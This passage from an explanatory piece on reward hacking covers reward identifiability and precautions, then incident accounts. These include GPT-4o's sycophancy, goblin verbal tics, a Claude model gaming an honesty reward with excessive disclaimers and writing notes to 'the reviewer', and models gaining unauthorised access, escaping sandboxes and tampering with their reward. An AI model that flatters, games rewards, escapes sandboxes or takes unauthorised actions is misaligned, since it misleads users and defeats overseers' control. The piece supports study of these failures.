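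These numbers are weak evidence about reward hacking in general. Singha programmed one annotator to give erratic scores at the traps, so the disagreement appeared exactly where the method depends on it. Average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Much of that drop was trap reward that the method was meant to give up, but an agent that walked straight to the goal would have earned about 8. The trained policy therefore seems to have avoided most traps without reliably reaching the goal. Another table in the paper lists only 10 trap visits for the method on a grid of the same size.

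The formula also has a flaw when values are negative, because uncertainty then raises an action's score. For example, an action with an estimated value of −2 scores −1 when λU is 1. The paper's proof that scores stay non-negative assumes non-negative values, but each step in the grid gives a reward of −0.1. The method was also tested on two simulated walking robots but has not been tried on language models, so the stronger evidence for penalising disagreement in language models comes from the ensemble studies.

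### Rewards that the data cannot separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited, so more data does not always reveal the intended reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example for tasks with a definite end. A reward of −1 per step encourages an agent to finish quickly, while +1 per step encourages it never to finish. If people compare clips of equal length and judge them by total reward, both rewards predict the same choices.

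Most methods for learning a reward pick one that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the best choice may be a reward that does not fit the data. In their example, a driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver either always speeds or speeds only when late. These two explanations predict 100 and 50 km/h, respectively, when the driver is on time. Predicting 75 can be wrong by at most 25, while either of the other predictions can be wrong by 50. Neither explanation predicts 75, so the reward that leads to this prediction is certainly not the driver's own.

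The same halving applies to estimates of how much better one policy is than another. The rewards that fit the data give a range of possible differences, and the midpoint has half the worst-case error of an endpoint. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the range ran from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20 and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint happened to have the right sign, but the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to tell which policy was better.

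The best compromise depends on how the developer measures error. If half the plausible rewards favour steering left round an obstacle and half favour steering right, the average direction leads straight into it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a later version of the work, describes choosing a policy directly and measuring its loss as the gap from the best policy under each possible reward. With this measure, minimising the largest loss is minimax regret. Scheme B in the opening example is a compromise of this kind, because it is the best in neither situation but is never much worse than the best.

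The calculation can also show that even the best compromise could lose more than the developer can accept. The developer then needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. The limit on loss holds only if the intended reward is among the candidates. If every candidate reward for the coding assistant ignores security, for example, the worst case doesn't account for insecure code.

### Precautions and the training budget

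Some of these precautions need no extra policy runs. The developer can calculate the effect of a cap and use best-of-n sampling to compare an ensemble with a single reward model. Other precautions add a setting that may need tuning, such as the weight of a chi-squared penalty. For the variance penalty, Coste and colleagues found that many reasonable values of λ worked well, so a developer could probably choose one without a search.

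To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, the developer can compare what it costs with a sound grader and what it saves with an exploitable one. By expected value, it is worth using if

p > cost / (cost + saving)

Choosing B over A loses 10 points with a sound grader and gains 35 with an exploitable one, which gives the 22% from the opening example. The developer can estimate the loss by training with and without the precaution. The gain is harder to measure because it appears only when a policy finds a flaw. The developer could plant a known flaw in the test suite, train a small model with and without the precaution, and compare the two policies on the intact suite. This would show how well the precaution handles that flaw, but it might work differently on an unknown one.

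## Releasing the trained model and correcting the reward

Some flaws in a reward appear only after release, when a model answers far more requests than any test contains. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such cases. In one, an update that rewarded users' approval made ChatGPT flatter people. In the other, a reward for a playful style made it mention goblins often.

### A reward based on users' ratings

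ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it already used. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report training runs that left out one change at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

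Testing reward changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a release includes three changes, each of which raises the reward for a flattering answer by 0.08 relative to a candid one. With β at 0.1, the exponential formula from the section on screening implies that each change multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.8), or 2.2. If the old model flatters users 5% of the time, any one change raises this to about 10%, which a small test might miss, while all three together raise it to 37%.

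The combined model generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on stored questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. Despite these testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

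The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a policy that wins ratings by flattery will do well on both the reward and the test. The expert testers provided a more independent check, but a developer who blocked every release because of a hunch would also block many good ones. A better response is to test the hunch, which can be done without a training run. For example, the developer could write 200 requests in which the user is mistaken and count how often each model agrees. If, hypothetically, the old model agrees 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the difference is more than three standard errors.

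OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people came to regret the advice they had liked. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and a flattered user may stay satisfied.

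OpenAI also said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts could now block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

### Goblins outside the personality that rewarded them

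In the second case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the fault to one reward. After users complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" in the check, and they found that its use had risen by 175% since the launch. The word's frequency did not look alarming at the time, but it rose again with GPT-5.4.

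This time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to audit outputs from reinforcement learning. The audit compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs that contained either word.

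Comparing outputs for the same task helps avoid mistaking a difference between tasks for a reward for particular words. Suppose a grader gives every fantasy story 0.8 and every science explanation 0.6, regardless of wording. If 60 of 100 stories and 10 of 100 explanations mention a goblin, the outputs with goblins average 0.77 and the others 0.66. A comparison across all tasks would suggest that the grader rewards mentions of goblins. But within each task, outputs with and without goblins get the same score, and the overall gap appears only because stories score higher and mention goblins more often.

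If the Nerdy reward were neutral toward creature words, it would favor them in about half the datasets. Even with only 21 independent datasets, the smallest number that gives 76.2%, a share that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out from the others, which introduces some selection bias, but the concentration of goblins among Nerdy users had already pointed to the same reward. The percentage doesn't show how strongly the reward favored creature words in each dataset.

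The comparison also doesn't show whether the grader rewarded the creature words themselves or the playful writing around them. A developer could test this by replacing the goblin in each output with a plainer metaphor and scoring it again. If the score falls, the grader rewards the word, but if it stays the same, the grader probably rewards the style. In that case, removing one word from the training data may only lead the model to use another.

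OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the training prompt asked for that personality. But as training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one style to the others. The habit could also pass to later models, because developers may use a model's outputs to fine-tune it or a later model. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

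OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. A developer who starts each new run from the original model, as the section on revision recommends, can still reintroduce an old fault through the training data.

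For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the exception, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which is still in the model's weights.

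### Changes to rewards during the 2026 pauses

A developer who notices a fault during training can return to an earlier checkpoint before releasing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one, and to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, which consist of tasks, the tools the model can use, and a grader, to keep the model from learning the habits again. Returning to a checkpoint may be safer than training a habit away, because a policy can quickly relearn an old exploit, as Beigi and colleagues'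 policy did.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it rebuilt the software, required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, and recertified each repaired environment before using it again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Even under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about a faulty environment, so training continued on it.

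In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026), but much of the work during the pauses that followed went into containing and monitoring the models. Anthropic said it had paused some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

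OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also improved its reward models to detect unsafe behaviour across more tasks, and expanded training against exploiting weaknesses in graders and tools. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "more careful and consistent grading" among the reasons its new model, GPT-6 Astra, respected restrictions better. In a simulated test with very hard tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI also changed other parts of training, so the comparison can't show how much the grading contributed.

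Anthropic tested the role of faulty environments more directly by training a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved as much. Like Anthropic's earlier production-training study, this shows that training on hackable environments can cause wider misbehaviour. But all 80 environments were faulty, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few faulty ones do in a normal mix.

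It also does not settle what caused the July incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic investigated why its Mythos 5 model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it, so a developer may find a remedy without finding the cause.

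In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During this second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines on rewards. AI agents and people should both review the training datasets, graders should penalise attempts to exploit an environment, and automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. These recommendations are not evidence that the measures work, and a grader can penalise only the exploits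 it detects.

### Releasing in stages

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. The company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The developer of the coding assistant can use similar stages on a smaller scale: first colleagues, then perhaps 1% of users, then everyone. During the second stage, the developer should keep both the old and new models in use to compare them. As the GPT-4o case shows, a trial with few users doesn't help if the developer measures only whether those users like the result.

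Some changes show up in a word count. Suppose the developer compares 20,000 answers from each model, and a word appears in 20 of the old model's answers and 55 of the new one's. The rise is 175%, the same as for "goblin", and about four standard errors. The developer needs a high threshold because they don't know which word to look for. In a scan of 50,000 words, more than 1,000 would rise by over two standard errors by chance, but only one or two would rise by over four. The developer should also count each feature and type of request separately. If a feature accounts for 2.5% of use, a sample of 20,000 answers includes only about 500 from it.

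To detect flattery or poor advice, which a word count won't reveal, the developer has to read complaints and a random sample of conversations, and compare both models' responses to the same requests. The developer should also decide before the release which results would trigger a rollback, since it is tempting to excuse a bad result afterwards.

The developer should keep the old model's weights, system prompt and the software that runs it, and practise switching back, so that a rollback is quick. Changing the system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, but it doesn't help customers who use the model with their own instructions.

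### Tracing a fault to one signal

Going back to the old model gives the developer time to find the cause. Suppose users complain that the coding assistant's programs catch every error and hide it, so a program that has failed looks as if it had worked. The developer can trace the habit in five steps:

1. Give the old and new models the same requests, and check that the new one hides errors more often.
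2. See whether the habit is concentrated in one feature or one kind of request.
3. Take stored training outputs for each request, and compare the score from each part of the reward for programs with and without the habit.
4. Remove the habit from some of these programs and score them again.
5. Change the part of the reward that favoured the habit, remove examples of it from the training data, and retrain with everything else the same.

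In this case, the third step might point to tests that check only whether a program finishes without crashing, which one can pass by hiding its errors.

The first four steps need no new training, but the third works only if the developer saved the outputs and the separate scores during training. As an illustration, the 768,000 answers from a 1,000-step run would take up about 15 gigabytes at 20 kilobytes each, and storing them would cost almost nothing compared with the run.

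If no part of the reward favours the habit, the cause may be in the data or in an interaction between several changes. The developer can train from the same checkpoint several times, leaving out a different change each time. With four changes, this takes at least four runs, plus one with all the changes for comparison, so it makes sense only after the developer has looked for the cause in the stored outputs and not found it.

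### What a reward report contains

Tracing is much easier if the developer has recorded what changed and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers publish such a record, called a reward report. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. A reward report describes what a system optimises, and its authors update it as the system changes. It has six parts. The entries in the table are illustrative.

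| Part of the report | Possible entry for the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| System details | Version, developer, release date and contact |
| Optimisation intent | Programs that work for users; known failures, such as stored answers |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can report harm |
| Implementation | Graders, weights, caps, β and practice problems |
| Evaluation | Held-out tasks, number of seeds and reviewers' findings |
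| System maintenance | Review dates, events that require an update, and a change log |

The change log might record that the developer raised the weight on readability from 0.2 to 0.3 because users found the code hard to follow. It would also give the expected effect and the rejected alternatives. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, add that the report should state what evidence would challenge the designers' assumptions. They argue that a series of model cards would not be enough, because model cards don't record why designers chose a learning method or what they expected from it. The paper includes a complete example for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

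For the GPT-4o update, an entry on the ratings could have stated that users sometimes reward agreement, and that the new signal should be judged worse if the model agreed more with mistaken users. Someone would then have had a reason to measure that agreement. The entry would have been less useful without the ratings' weight, since OpenAI's explanation depends on how much the ratings and the other changes weakened the primary reward. The report would probably not have predicted the goblins, because OpenAI did not know that the Nerdy reward favoured them, but it would have shown when that reward was added to training and which models had used it.

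Neither paper tests whether reward reports prevent failures. If a developer publishes every detail, competitors could copy the reward, and a later model could memorise the answers if the exact tests ended up in its training data. The developer can instead keep the complete report internal and publish a version without the test cases and exact weights, though outsiders then have less to check.

Some documents already have part of this structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. An entry from 9 September, six days after publication, clarifies how one of the tests relates to the model's training and adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The log records corrections to the document, but a reward report would also record changes to the reward.
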